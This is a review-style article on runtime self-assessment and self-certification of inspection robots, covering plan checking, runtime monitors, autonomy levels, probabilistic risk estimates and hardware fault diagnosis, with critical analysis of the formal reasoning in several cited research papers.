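# Robot self-assessment at run time: checking plans, replanning and reporting to people

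## What it means for a robot to check itself

Robot self-assessment is a robot's own estimate of whether, or how well, it can do a task in current conditions. It matters most for robots that work where people cannot easily go, such as underwater vehicles, offshore inspection robots and robots in nuclear plants. The operator who supervises the robot is often far away and may know little about robotics. Some designers therefore give the robot software that compares its situation with stated criteria, changes the plan when a criterion no longer holds, and reports the change to the operator. Self-certification is a narrower term for cases where the criteria come from the conditions under which a regulator or assessor approved the robot for use.

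For example, an inspection robot on an offshore platform might have four inspection points left on its route. Each point uses 7 watt-hours (Wh), including travel, and the return to the charging dock uses 12 Wh, so the rest of the plan needs 40 Wh. The battery has only 35 Wh left. The robot drops one point, which reduces the plan to 33 Wh, and sends its operator a message saying that it skipped point 4 because the battery was 5 Wh short of what the full route needed.

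Checking a plan, replanning and reporting to people are separate jobs, and a robot can do one well and the next badly. If its battery gauge is faulty, a plan can pass the check and still leave the robot without power halfway home. A robot with an accurate gauge but a crude planner may skip the one weld that the operator was worried about.

The robot can make this check because its planner represents each skill as an action with preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can start, and effects, the facts that it changes. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) surveys software that plans this way. Inspecting a point, for example, requires a working camera and at least 7 Wh of charge; afterwards the point counts as inspected and the battery has 7 Wh less. The software can then simulate the whole plan before the robot moves. The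 battery starts at 35 Wh, and all four inspections pass, leaving 7 Wh. The trip home, the fifth action, needs 12 Wh and fails. The robot therefore finds the problem before it starts the first action, even though that action's own preconditions are met.

Researchers developed STRIPS, the first language for such descriptions, specifically for robots. The main one today, PDDL, grew out of a planning competition in 1998 and can also describe actions that take time, with conditions that must hold at the start, at the end or throughout. Many robots plan a fixed sequence, as if every action will have the effects in its description, and replan when something unexpected happens. After each action, the software updates its record of the world and plans again if an observation doesn't match what it predicted. This takes little computation, but, as Wertheim and Brafman point out, such a planner does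 not weigh uncertain outcomes against each other or choose actions in order to gather information. If a strong wind raises the energy needed for a point from 7 Wh to 9 Wh, the robot finds out only by using the 9 Wh.

### Approval before deployment, and why it runs out

Whether a robot may be deployed at all is a legal question. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 workshop paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which are the rules, policies and laws of an acknowledged authority. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that guide a developer in proving compliance. A certificate does not guarantee safety. *Certification of Safe and Trusted Robotic Inspection of Assets*, by Dinmohammadi, Flynn and colleagues, similarly says that certification means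 the law can regard the robot as safe enough and the remaining risk as acceptable.

The evidence behind a certificate comes from verification and validation. Verification establishes whether a system matches its requirements, for example whether the software ever approves a plan that needs more energy than the battery holds. Validation establishes whether the finished system behaves as intended in its real setting and serves the people around it, for example whether an operator who reads "point 4 skipped" knows what to do. In formal verification, engineers write the requirement in a precise language and prove mathematically that the system, or a model of it, meets the requirement. The most popular form is model checking, in which a program examines every possible execution of the model.

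A check that relies on a model is limited because no finite model can fully describe an environment such as the sea, with its currents and drifting silt. Engineers can simplify and accept some error, test widely, or watch the system while it runs. To watch it, they use a runtime monitor, a small program that receives events from the running system, compares them with the expected behaviour, and acts when the two differ, for example by writing a log entry, alerting the user or starting a countermeasure.

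The limits of certification also justify monitoring. Certification usually assumes that the hazards are finite, that experts can list them in advance, and that the list won't change during the machine's life. Fisher and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for complex autonomous systems. Such a system can meet a nearly infinite number of situations, and a safety analysis may fail completely once someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not foresee. The burden of proof is heavy even for foreseen hazards. In aviation, a catastrophic failure typically has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

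As a robot wears out, its arms lose accuracy and its sensors drift. Dinmohammadi and colleagues note that a degraded inspection robot can become less likely to detect a defect, as well as slower and more expensive to run. Missed defects are an awkward failure because the robot can still complete its round while leaving a crack in a pipe undetected. The robot's surroundings also change, and at some point the robot or the place it works in no longer quite matches what the regulator approved.

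After a change, the owner could recall the robot and have it certified again, but many changes don't affect safety, and the robot could have carried on. Fisher and colleagues propose self-certification to distinguish the changes that affect safety from those that don't. It consists of techniques for assessing whether the system "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". They expect the robot to detect that it has left those bounds, or is about to, and to act to stop matters getting worse, but they don't expect it to recertify itself.

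The battery robot can illustrate the difference between this and ordinary self-assessment. Suppose its approval depends on docking with 5 Wh in reserve. The shortened route needs 33 Wh, so the total with the reserve is 38 Wh, still more than the 35 Wh in the battery. The robot must drop a second point, which lowers that total to 31 Wh. The battery and the shortened route are the same as before, but the answer changed because the criterion came from the approval.

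### Where the term comes from

In ordinary regulatory usage, a manufacturer self-certifies by declaring that its own product conforms to the rules. The robotic sense of "self-certify" comes from the inspection industry, where it at first concerned oil rigs more than robots.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) proposed that robots built into an asset could let the asset certify itself continuously during normal operation. The foundation is the charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and assures ships, energy plants and other expensive, dangerous assets. Inspectors usually visit these assets at fixed intervals, and the work is laborious, costly and sometimes dangerous. The review cautioned that self-certification might not meet every current requirement. It called for a study, beginning with a small trial, of the scheme's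 feasibility, the level of assurance it could reach and its effect on regulators.

The review also noted that the robots themselves would need assurance, especially robots that learn. One remedy was to let a robot learn, then switch the learning off permanently and test the result. This makes certification possible but gives up part of the reason for having a learning robot. More broadly, the review warned that assurance and regulation were among the biggest obstacles to the benefits of robotics. The University of York (2017) gave a similar warning and added that some of the organisations pushing the technology hardest were unfamiliar with established safety engineering.

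David Lane, the review's first-named author, and two colleagues later proposed that robots in extreme environments should themselves have to certify that they can operate safely. They made the proposal in *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*, a one-page letter to *Nature* (Robu, Flynn and Lane, 2018). They were again concerned about learning, because a robot that picks up a flawed model of its environment, or a risky habit, could damage the pipeline it came to inspect. They wanted the robot to collect data as it carries out its task and check the data against its mission plan, with minimal input from operators. They also called for advances in certification techniques to match those in robotics, but did not explain in the short letter who would set the standard a robot must meet.

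Later that year, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, credited the industry's foresight reviews with a vision of robots that track their current performance, predict their future performance, and judge both against a predefined certification scheme. This is a slightly generous reading of the 2016 review, whose passage on self-certification is mostly about the asset, but it fairly describes what the researchers had by then set out to build.

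### Marking one's own work

The obvious objection to self-checking is that a system should not assess its own work. If a robot has learned a wrong map of the seabed, it will judge its plan by the same map, and the plan will pass. Lloyd's Register Foundation described a related problem in robots that build knowledge from other robots' data, calling it "who checks the data checker".

A first reply is that both the criteria and the checker can come from outside the part of the robot being examined. In the scheme of Fisher and colleagues, which is part of an architecture of four internal models, the monitors come from the original certification. To obtain approval, a developer normally writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and lists the assumptions behind it. Engineers turn those assumptions into monitors. A monitor for the 5 Wh reserve would be a few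 lines of code, which people can verify far more easily than a whole robot.

This is a good reply, but its weak point is the translation of safety cases into monitors. Safety cases are large, informal documents, so Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, and they leave open whether the documents will contain enough detail. If an engineer misses an assumption, no monitor will check it. It also matters who writes the criteria. Wertheim and Brafman suggest that the model of a skill, with its preconditions and effects, can count as a kind of certificate. But programmers and users write those models, and a certificate in the regulatory sense requires an independent body.

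Zhao and colleagues separate the checker from the planner differently, in an underwater vehicle that must find a panel and turn a valve. One program plans the mission, while a second, independent program keeps recalculating the probability of success and of disaster, and can trigger an abort or a restart. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. The independence is only partial, since the checker takes the planner's policy as given and relies on the same sensors. If a sensor fails to register muddy water, both programs will treat the water as clear. Zhao and colleagues argue that the checker could still raise the alarm, because the vehicle would go on searching without finding the panel or registering poor visibility, and several estimates would depart from past experience at once. That seems plausible, but they do not test it.

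### Before, during and after the task

An assessment before the task helps someone decide whether to launch. For the underwater vehicle, Zhao and colleagues describe the mission as six states, including searching, poor visibility, success and catastrophic failure, with a probability for each step from one to another. They simulated 49 missions. At one of its two speeds, the vehicle took 1,566 steps from the searching state, and 85 of them led to the next stage. Experts had put the chance of this at between 1% and 10% per step, and the method gives their opinion as much weight as 300 observations. The low estimate is therefore (300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566), or 4.7%, and the high one is (300 × 0.10 + 85) / (300 + 1,566), or 6.2%. The true value in the simulation was 5%.

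Catastrophic failures must be estimated differently because there may be none to count, and an ordinary average would then soon make the robot look almost perfect. The method starts from a partial belief, 90% confidence that the failure cannot happen, and takes the most pessimistic estimate consistent with it. After the 49 missions, the estimated probability of catastrophic failure was 3.2 in 100,000 per step in the unsafe state, about three times the true rate in the simulation. The combined estimates gave the vehicle an 85.7% to 96.1% chance of completing its next mission and a 0.08% to 0.16% chance of a catastrophic failure during it.

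During the task, the starting point is wherever the robot now is, and computing power is scarce. The most demanding algebra is therefore done before departure, producing a formula into which the robot only has to substitute new estimates. In the fiftieth mission, the range for the probability of success widened over the first hundred steps and then narrowed, because a few early observations happened to disagree with the earlier missions. A designer who sets the alarm at the bottom of that range should probably expect some false alarms early on.

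After a task, the robot uses its record of the mission to set starting estimates for the next one. If the inspection robot used 8 Wh per point instead of 7, its next plan should start from 8. People also want an account of the mission. In 2016, Lloyd's Register Foundation expected that within ten to fifteen years robots would "brief and debrief their plans and activities" in simple dialogue.

### What the report is for

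Apart from any legal duty to explain, the purpose of a report depends on who has the authority to decide. Aerospace engineers describe that authority with a scale called Pilot Authority and Control of Tasks (PACT), which has six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 are each divided in two. The table applies the version that Fisher and colleagues give to the robot with 35 Wh.

| PACT level | Who does what | The robot's message about its battery |
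|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does the whole task except the actual operation | None beyond the gauge reading |
| 1 | The system suggests options when asked | A list of routes that fit 35 Wh, on request |
| 2 | The system suggests options | The same list, unprompted |
| 3 | The system suggests options and proposes one | The list, with a recommendation to skip point 4 |
| 4a | The system chooses, and acts if the human approves | A request for consent to skip point 4 |
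| 4b | The system chooses, and acts unless the human disapproves | Notice that it will skip point 4, with time to object |
| 5a | The system chooses, acts and informs the human | News that it has skipped point 4 |
| 5b | The system does everything autonomously | None |

The message is worded almost the same at 4a and 5a, but it serves a different purpose. A request for consent has to tell the operator what the robot will skip, what the alternatives are, and how long they have to decide before the battery level forces the choice. At 4b the timing matters more than the wording, since silence counts as agreement and the robot cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one who has stepped away. At 5a the operator has nothing left to decide about this step, and the message keeps them up to date on the mission.

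Moving down the scale and asking a human more often is not always safer. Lloyd's Register Foundation calls it a myth that even a skilled operator can suddenly take control of a system that has been running by itself. Whether a takeover succeeds depends on how much the person must absorb, how long they have, how well trained they are and how closely they were paying attention beforehand. The review concludes that a robot may sometimes do better to keep making the decisions itself, including a decision to pause gracefully. A robot whose battery is 5 Wh short has time to ask for consent, but one losing track of its position in a strong current may leave the operator only seconds to understand a situation that developed over an hour.

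## A drone that tests whether it is still within its certificate

Fisher and colleagues designed their self-certification scheme for the upper levels of the PACT scale, where there will probably be no operator who can step in quickly, so software has to make the choices that a pilot or driver used to make. They assign these choices to one component, a rational agent, which is a program that uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans to select actions. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true, such as "the antenna works", and a plan is a rule for what to do when certain beliefs hold. Because the reasons for a decision are stored as data, the program can list them for a user, and engineers can try to prove in advance which decisions it will make.

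The agent consults four models of the system and its work.

| Model | What it holds | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | The assumptions, expectations and precautions behind the system's approval | The safety case and fault analysis from the original certification |
| Self model | The components, how they fit together and how each should behave | The engineers' design, with updates from health monitoring during use |
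| Task model | Goals, tasks and schedules | The mission, for example the inspections due on an oil rig or a wind turbine |
| Interaction model | How to communicate with operators and other people, and what to tell them | Knowledge of the users and of the place where the system will work |

Self-certification relies mainly on the safety model, which describes the certified bounds, and the self model, which describes what the system can currently do. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the self model with a sensor that should provide 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. The agent might then notify the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors.

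The slower rate doesn't by itself put the system outside its certified bounds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 cm between updates at the normal rate and 10 cm at the lower one. Whether 10 cm is acceptable depends on the clearance assumed in the safety case, and has to be checked with the safety model. At half speed the robot again travels only 5 cm between updates, so slowing down might be enough to keep it within bounds.

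A sensor that delivers wrong data on time is harder to detect. The agent may notice the error if the self model also describes what the data should look like. It would then notice a depth reading of minus 40 metres, but not a slow drift within the plausible range. The self model also has to stay accurate as components wear, and for that the scheme relies on prognostics, methods that predict how long a component will last.

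All this was a proposal in 2018, and the drone is only a worked example. It can show whether the reasoning is consistent, but not how well a real aircraft would perform.

### The damaged antenna

The drone's interaction model requires it to send its flight status to the user, through a ground control station, at least once a second. Fisher and colleagues write this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

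□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The box means "always", and the diamond with its bound means "at some point within one second". Together they mean that at every moment of the flight, the drone will send its status within the next second.

The self model contains a definition of a working antenna:

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

The antenna works if and only if the drone can send information to the user and receive information from the user. The letters x and y stand for the contents of the messages. The drone's health-monitoring system then detects damage to the antenna it uses to transmit, and the example continues as follows.

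1. The damage report updates the self model, and the agent adds the belief B¬working(antenna), meaning that the antenna is not working.
2. A runtime monitor attached to the safety model infers ¬send(x, user), meaning that the drone cannot send.
3. A drone that cannot send cannot report its status every second. The monitor therefore treats the requirement as violated and alerts the agent to a safety-critical communication failure.
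4. The agent assesses how serious the failure is and decides whether to compensate for it or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

The inference in step 2 is invalid. The definition says that a working antenna can do two things, so an antenna that isn't working has lost at least one of them:

¬working(antenna) ⇔ (¬send(x, user) ∨ ¬receive(y, user))

That leaves three ways for the antenna to be broken, and in one of them the drone can still do what the requirement asks.

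| Can the drone send? | Can it receive? | Is the antenna "working"? | Can it report every second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

In the next step of the example, Fisher and colleagues say that the agent may find that only receiving has failed, in which case the drone can satisfy the requirement by using the antenna just to send. This is sensible to check, but it means the monitor had not established that sending had failed.

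The damage report concerned the transmitting antenna, which makes a loss of sending the more likely fault, but the self model's formula could only record this as "not working". A better self model would record the ability to send and the ability to receive separately. It would also distinguish being able to send from actually sending, since the example uses the same symbol for both. A drone that loses its signal for a tenth of a second briefly loses the ability to send, but it breaks the requirement only if a full second passes without a message.

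If the monitor can't tell which half of the antenna has failed, I would accept a precautionary warning that assumes the worse half and lets the agent investigate. But an emergency landing has risks of its own. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its connection, while a delivery robot moves about below. The drone could land on the robot, and this danger is greater in a city, where dense concrete buildings weaken the signal and the drone has to land more often. A false alarm about the antenna could make such a drone land and cause the accident that the rule was supposed to prevent.

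The drone also can't easily find out which half has failed. It could send a message and wait for a reply, but if it can't receive, it will get no reply whether or not the message arrived. It would need other evidence, such as a measurement of the power leaving the transmitter or a test with a second radio.

### A monitor that can leave the question open

The drone's monitor needed a verdict for cases where the requirement might or might not still hold. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a monitor that has one. It checks the requirement against every future that a model of the system still allows. The verdict is "true" if the requirement holds in all of them, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The drone's monitor should have given an "inconclusive" verdict for an antenna that had failed in an unknown way.

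The test case is a rover that measures radiation at five waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. It may continue after a green reading, but must return to the entrance and abort the mission after an orange or red one. The engineers already had a design model of this behaviour in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes a system by the order in which events can occur. The monitor first checks whether the model permits each new event, and rejects, for example, a move to another waypoint after a red reading. If the event is permitted, the monitor uses the model again to examine which sequences of events could still follow.

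Suppose the rover gets a red reading at its second waypoint. An ordinary monitor would detect no fault, because the rover has followed its model so far. The predictive monitor can already report that the rover will not complete its mission or visit all five waypoints, and that it will abort as required, although it has not yet done so. Ferrando and colleagues suggest passing such early verdicts to an operator or a replanner, which would give either more time to respond.

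The predictions hold if the rover behaves as designed, but Ferrando and colleagues state that the method does not predict physical or sensor failures that the model leaves out. To be useful to the drone, the model would have to include an antenna that can send but not receive. It would also need a clock, because the rover's requirements concern the order of events, whereas the drone's requirement sets a limit of one second.

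### From the safety case to the monitor

A monitor also needs the right requirement. Fisher and colleagues planned to translate the safety case by hand, and the translation has to capture every important constraint without slowing the system down. To automate the translation, engineers would need to know what notation and file format a safety case uses, and whether the relevant information is always in the same place.

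*Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) describes a translation of this kind for MASCOT, a pair of remotely operated robot arms that maintained the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion reactor in England. Replacing tiles inside the reactor took the arms two shifts a day for 18 months. A planned upgrade would let them carry out some basic repetitive operations without a human, which prompted a new safety design, mainly to protect the operator. The researchers turned the design document into a CSP model. Software could then check whether the model allowed a recorded sequence of events from the arms.

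This shows that people can translate a real safety document into a form a program can check. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the translation is complete, because the safety design is confidential. Checking recordings also finds violations only after they have happened, so a robot needs to run the same check while operating if it is to correct itself.

More recent work aims to keep the safety argument and the checks connected after the first translation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) considers a wheeled robot that visits four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility. A safety controller makes the robot patrol at full speed, slow down when radiation passes a first threshold, and stop to await retrieval when radiation passes a second. If an engineer edits the robot's requirements file, a software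 tool reruns the verification and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument.

Engineers can then attach labels to the claims in the argument. A label might identify the monitor for an assumption, or flag a claim for review if confidence in it falls below 0.95. This partly answers the 2018 question about where to find the requirements, since engineers could find them through the safety argument. But engineers still insert the labels by hand, and the monitors that would use them are future work.

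Writing the formula correctly remains difficult. One requirement for the nuclear robot is, in words, that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula given for it is:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here F means "at some point", rad = 1 is warning-level radiation, and sw = 1 is the slower mode. The formula is true if, with probability 1, radiation is at some point at warning level while the robot is in its slower mode. A robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth would satisfy it. If radiation never rises on some missions, the formula is false even for a robot that always responds correctly. A formula closer to the wording would be G (rad = 1 → F sw = 1), where G means "always". Under this formula, each warning must lead to the slower mode.

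The mistake may have no effect on the robot's behaviour, because Abeywickrama and colleagues also have a separate requirement, in CSP, that only the matching speed command may follow each radiation reading. But the formula, like the drone's alarm, doesn't match the English explanation beside it. Automation doesn't remove this problem, because the tool checks the formula and puts the result in the safety argument. A reader who relies on the English explanation will think that the tool has checked something else.

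### Proving what the agent will decide

When the monitor correctly detects that the drone has lost the ability to send, the agent still has to respond properly. Fisher and colleagues propose using model checking to verify this response across every combination of beliefs and choices that the agent can reach.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied the method to a small four-wheeled robot for nuclear inspection. Dennis, too, was an author of the 2018 paper. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate rational agent can stop it. The agent has just one plan. When the laser scanner measures an obstacle less than 5 cm away, the agent receives the belief "too close", issues a stop command and adds the belief "stopped". The requirement for the model checker was:

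□(B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

Whenever the agent believes that it is too close to an obstacle, it must eventually believe that it has stopped. The agent passed.

The original safety requirement told the robot to stop immediately. Benjumea and colleagues had to weaken this to "eventually" because their model checker can't handle explicit times. They acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, and one that is only required to stop eventually may hit the wall first.

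The proof is also about the agent's beliefs. The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" straight after issuing the command, so the belief would appear even if the brakes had failed, and engineers need other evidence that the robot itself stops. Using a simplified model of the software between the agent and the wheels, Benjumea and colleagues proved that a stop request replaces every speed command with zero. They also tested the robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving. It stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold.

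In simulation, the navigation software steered the robot too close to walls so often that the researchers had to adjust its settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. This is good evidence that the robot needs an independent check. However, the agent was not fully independent, because it ran on the same computer as the navigation software and used the same laser scanner. Neither would detect an obstacle that the scanner missed. The researchers say that a final version should have separate processors and duplicate sensors.

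A similar proof for the drone could establish that whenever the agent believes it can't send, it switches to another channel or lands, but it would not establish that the belief is true. Fisher and colleagues suggest also model checking the whole system against an environment in which any subsystem may fail at any time, though they do not report having done so. The result would depend on which failures the engineers put into the environment. If they modelled the antenna as either working or failing completely, the model checker would never check the case where the drone can send but not receive.

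### The odds of completing the mission

Neither proof includes probabilities, but an agent choosing between continuing and landing needs to know how likely each option is to end badly. In the 2018 architecture, this belongs to the task model, where engineers are supposed to verify that plans balance risk against mission goals.

Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the architecture paper, show how the risk could be calculated for an underwater vehicle. Their risk model has six states in three layers. The top layer contains normal operation, such as searching for the valve panel, the middle layer contains unsafe conditions, such as poor visibility, and the bottom layer contains failures. The top layer can come from the planner's existing model, while engineers derive the other two from a traditional analysis of what might go wrong. If that analysis misses a type of failure, the risk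 model gives it no probability.

A separate planner chooses between two search speeds. In the simulation, the vehicle has a 5% chance per step of moving on from the search at the first speed and a 3% chance at the second. On its fiftieth mission it uses the first speed 75% of the time, so the combined chance is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 3%, or 4.5% per step. Once every step has such a probability, the engineers can ask the model checker about the whole mission:

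P=? [true U (s = 6)]

This query returns the probability that the vehicle eventually reaches state 6, catastrophic failure, and it produced the range of 0.08% to 0.16% given earlier. The same query for state 3 returns the chance of success.

The range for catastrophic failure depends heavily on the pessimistic estimate for the unsafe state. If θ is the expert's initial confidence that such a failure cannot happen there, then after n steps in that state without a failure, the estimated probability of failure per step is at most:

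(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

When θ is 90% and n is large, this is about 0.041 divided by n. The published estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, which was safely above the true rate, therefore corresponds to about 1,300 steps without a failure.

By the same formula, the estimate would have fallen below the true rate of 1 in 100,000 after about 4,100 steps without a failure, and a vehicle with that failure rate has a 96% chance of getting that far. An expert who is too optimistic can make the estimate too optimistic. If the expert had started with 99% confidence instead of 90%, the estimate after 1,300 steps would have been about 3 in a million, less than a third of the true rate.

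A belief of 90% needs justification, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence of development to a strict safety standard could support beliefs of this kind. The evidence that persuaded the regulator to certify the robot therefore also determines how much risk its checker calculates during a mission.

The numbers also come from a favourable test. Although the paper's abstract refers to data from a real deployment, the 50 missions are simulations that all use the same probabilities, based on information from PANDORA, a project that built underwater vehicles. If the water on a new mission were much muddier than before, the ranges should keep widening as the observations departed from past experience, which could serve as a warning. Zhao and colleagues left that case for later work. They also left out how the vehicle would abort or restart once the checker had signalled the need.

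### People, repairs and new limits

Fisher and colleagues consider formal verification of the interaction model infeasible. They would rely on tests and user studies, designed around the particular users and the place where the system will work. But a monitor with a clock can check one part of the model, the rule about reporting every second. It can't check whether the person at the ground station reads the messages, or understands that a drone that still reports its status may no longer be able to receive commands.

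Engineers can also verify who is in control. In the nuclear robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the safety controller ignores the operator's commands whenever radiation is above the first threshold, and their verification covers this rule. The rule prevents an operator from driving the robot further into danger, but it would also prevent an operator from driving it out. At the second threshold, where radiation is by definition critical, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. The verification can show that the robot will stop, but someone else has to decide whether it should, because Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping near a hazard does not guarantee a safe state.

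The architecture does not cover how to return a system to its certified state after a failure. The drone may reconfigure its software to work around the antenna, but engineers would have to verify the changed system again. Fisher and colleagues also noted that regulation of autonomous systems was underdeveloped, so it was not yet clear what a certified autonomous system would be.

The 2025 framework includes a procedure for updating the safety argument after a change. Engineers would sort the argument's claims into valid, invalid and uncertain ones, then renew the evidence for the last two groups according to cost and importance. A tool could rerun the easy proofs, and people would review the difficult ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues have not yet implemented this procedure, only the part of the framework that applies before deployment.

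Bakirtzis and colleagues would let the certificate change as well. Under their proposal, a regulator approves a system for particular uses in particular settings, then revises the approval as evidence accumulates from laboratory tests, closely supervised trials and monitored deployment. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses and later widens the approval. A drone that could send but not receive might keep its approval for short flights over open fields but lose it for flights over a city. The drone's own monitors could supply some of the evidence, but the regulator would decide where the drone may fly.

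## An inspection robot that diagnoses its own hardware

The drone's self model existed only as a worked example. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built a model with a similar purpose and ran it on a real robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Husky. *Reliability and Safety of Autonomous Systems Based on Semantic Modelling for Self-Certification* (Zaki and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model works. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) describes the missions and the operator's display.

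The robot operated at a training site on land, laid out like an offshore electrical substation, where pipes and cables left it little room on either side. The intended customers run offshore wind farms. Mitchell and colleagues report that transporting engineers to such sites typically accounts for 80% of the cost of operation and maintenance. A robot stationed offshore could save many of those trips, unless it breaks down so often that engineers have to travel out to recover it.

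An operator first drove the Husky around the site so it could build a map, then marked two places for it to scan with a radar sensor that detects corrosion. A PDDL planner used this information to produce a sequence of movements and scans. During the mission, separate software monitored the battery, the motors and the motor drivers, the electronics that supply current to the motors.

### Components, states and relations

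The software stores its knowledge in an ontology, which describes the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them in a format that a program can reason with. For example, the ontology might contain the facts that every component has a maximum temperature and that a motor driver is a component. A program called a reasoner combines these to infer that a motor driver has a maximum temperature, although nobody entered that fact.

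For each important component, Zaki and colleagues add a diagnosis automaton, a small diagram of the states the component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Normal states, such as "on" or "ready", come from the datasheet, which might specify that a part needs 5 seconds to warm up. Sensed states, such as "high temperature", depend on a measurement. Possible states, such as "broken" or "ageing", come from experience or past data. Components without a sensor, such as the Husky's wheels, have no sensed states.

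| Component | What the robot measures | A state that matters for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Voltage and charge | Low voltage |
| Motor | Temperature | High temperature |
| Motor driver | Temperature and current | High temperature |
| Wheel | Nothing | Stuck |

Relations then connect a state of one component to a state of another. For example, the relation "may cause high temperature" runs from a hot motor driver to a hot motor. The verb shows how certain the link is, from "must" (absolutely certain) through "should" (very likely) to "could" (less possible). The verbs have no numbers attached, so the ontology can't be used to calculate how likely a chain of two or three links is, whereas the underwater vehicle's risk model could.

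A diagnosis on the robot has four steps:

1. About once a second, the software copies the latest sensor readings into the ontology.
2. Rules compare each reading with a reference value, usually from the component's datasheet.
3. If a reading is over its limit, the reasoner records that the component has entered a new state, such as "high temperature".
4. The reasoner uses the relations between states to look for a cause.

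Most of the criteria therefore come from the component manufacturers. Mitchell and colleagues also let an experienced operator change the fault thresholds while planning a mission, but warn that a badly chosen threshold could result in the mission being given priority over the robot's condition.

Both papers call this self-certification, but neither describes an approval with limits that the robot could check itself against. Zaki and colleagues point out that autonomous systems have no equivalent of the CE mark, which shows that an ordinary electronic product meets European safety requirements. The Husky instead assesses itself against limits that an operator could loosen before a difficult mission.

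### Why is the motor hot?

Zaki and colleagues criticise older diagnostic methods for separating faults from symptoms too neatly. One fault can cause another, several faults can produce the same symptom, and many parts have no sensor. Their main example has all three difficulties.

The temperature of the right motor rises above its limit. Two relations in the ontology could explain this. A hot motor driver may heat the motor, and so may a stuck wheel. The driver's temperature is also above its limit, which Zaki and colleagues take as confirmation that the driver heated the motor. The reasoner can't conclude anything about the wheel, which has no sensor.

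The conclusion does not follow. The reasoner had no means of detecting a stuck wheel, so it would have found no sign of one even if a cable had wrapped around the axle. The relations are also too weak to confirm that the driver heated the motor, since they only list this as something that "may" happen.

The driver's high temperature doesn't settle the matter either. The relation between driver and motor is symmetric, so the reasoner may apply it in both directions. Each component may heat the other, and Zaki and colleagues acknowledge that the direction remains open. A stuck wheel could also heat the motor, which could then heat the driver, though they don't follow the relation back to the wheel.

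| What went wrong first | How the heat could spread | Motor | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver overheated | Driver to motor | Hot | Hot |
| The motor overheated | Motor to driver | Hot | Hot |
| The wheel got stuck | Wheel to motor to driver | Hot | Hot |

All three explanations fit the readings, so the correct diagnosis is that the cause is unknown. If the report names the driver as the cause, an engineer may travel offshore with a new driver and find that the robot needed a cable cut off its wheel instead.

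The robot probably has enough data for a better diagnosis. It could record whether the driver or the motor started to warm up first. Heat takes time to spread, so one reading a second should be frequent enough. A motor draws more current when its wheel is stuck, which the driver's current sensor could detect. The laser scanners could show whether the robot was moving as commanded. None of these clues is conclusive, but each would make some explanations less likely.

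The method works better when the readings differ. If the motor is hot and the driver is cool, the driver probably isn't the cause, and it is reasonable to suspect the wheel. This may be how the software passed a test that required it to recognise a possible wheel problem.

### Five tests and a stopwatch

The missions lasted between 5 and 30 minutes. Zaki and colleagues induced faults at random intervals, and report that the robot also met some faults of its own, which the software handled. They list five test cases:

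- predicting low battery voltage;
- predicting a high temperature in the motor driver;
- detecting simultaneous faults in the motor and the driver current;
- finding the root cause when two components affect a third;
- recognising a possible problem in a wheel, which has no sensor.

The system passed all five cases. This shows that the rules, the robot's sensor data and the mission software can work together on a real machine, but it is weak evidence about how often the diagnoses would be right. The people who built the ontology also chose the cases, so they were not a random sample of everything that can go wrong with a Husky. Even if they had been, a system that handled only 55% of faults would pass all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five passes also don't give a rate of false alarms, which an operator would want to know before relying on the warnings.

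The team also used the reasoner to test the ontology for consistency and completeness. A knowledge engineer and an expert on the Husky's hardware then reviewed the results by hand. The automatic check can find contradictory entries, but it can miss a wrong temperature limit that is consistent with everything else. The hot-motor example suggests that expert review can also miss problems, because the reasoning it is meant to demonstrate includes a doubtful step.

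Speed is less of a concern. The reasoner processed a 2,200-kilobyte ontology in 10 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time between readings. Zaki and colleagues measured this after the mission by running recorded sensor data on a separate computer. On the robot, the reasoner would probably take longer because it would share the processor with mapping, navigation and planning. But it could be many times slower and still finish before the next reading.

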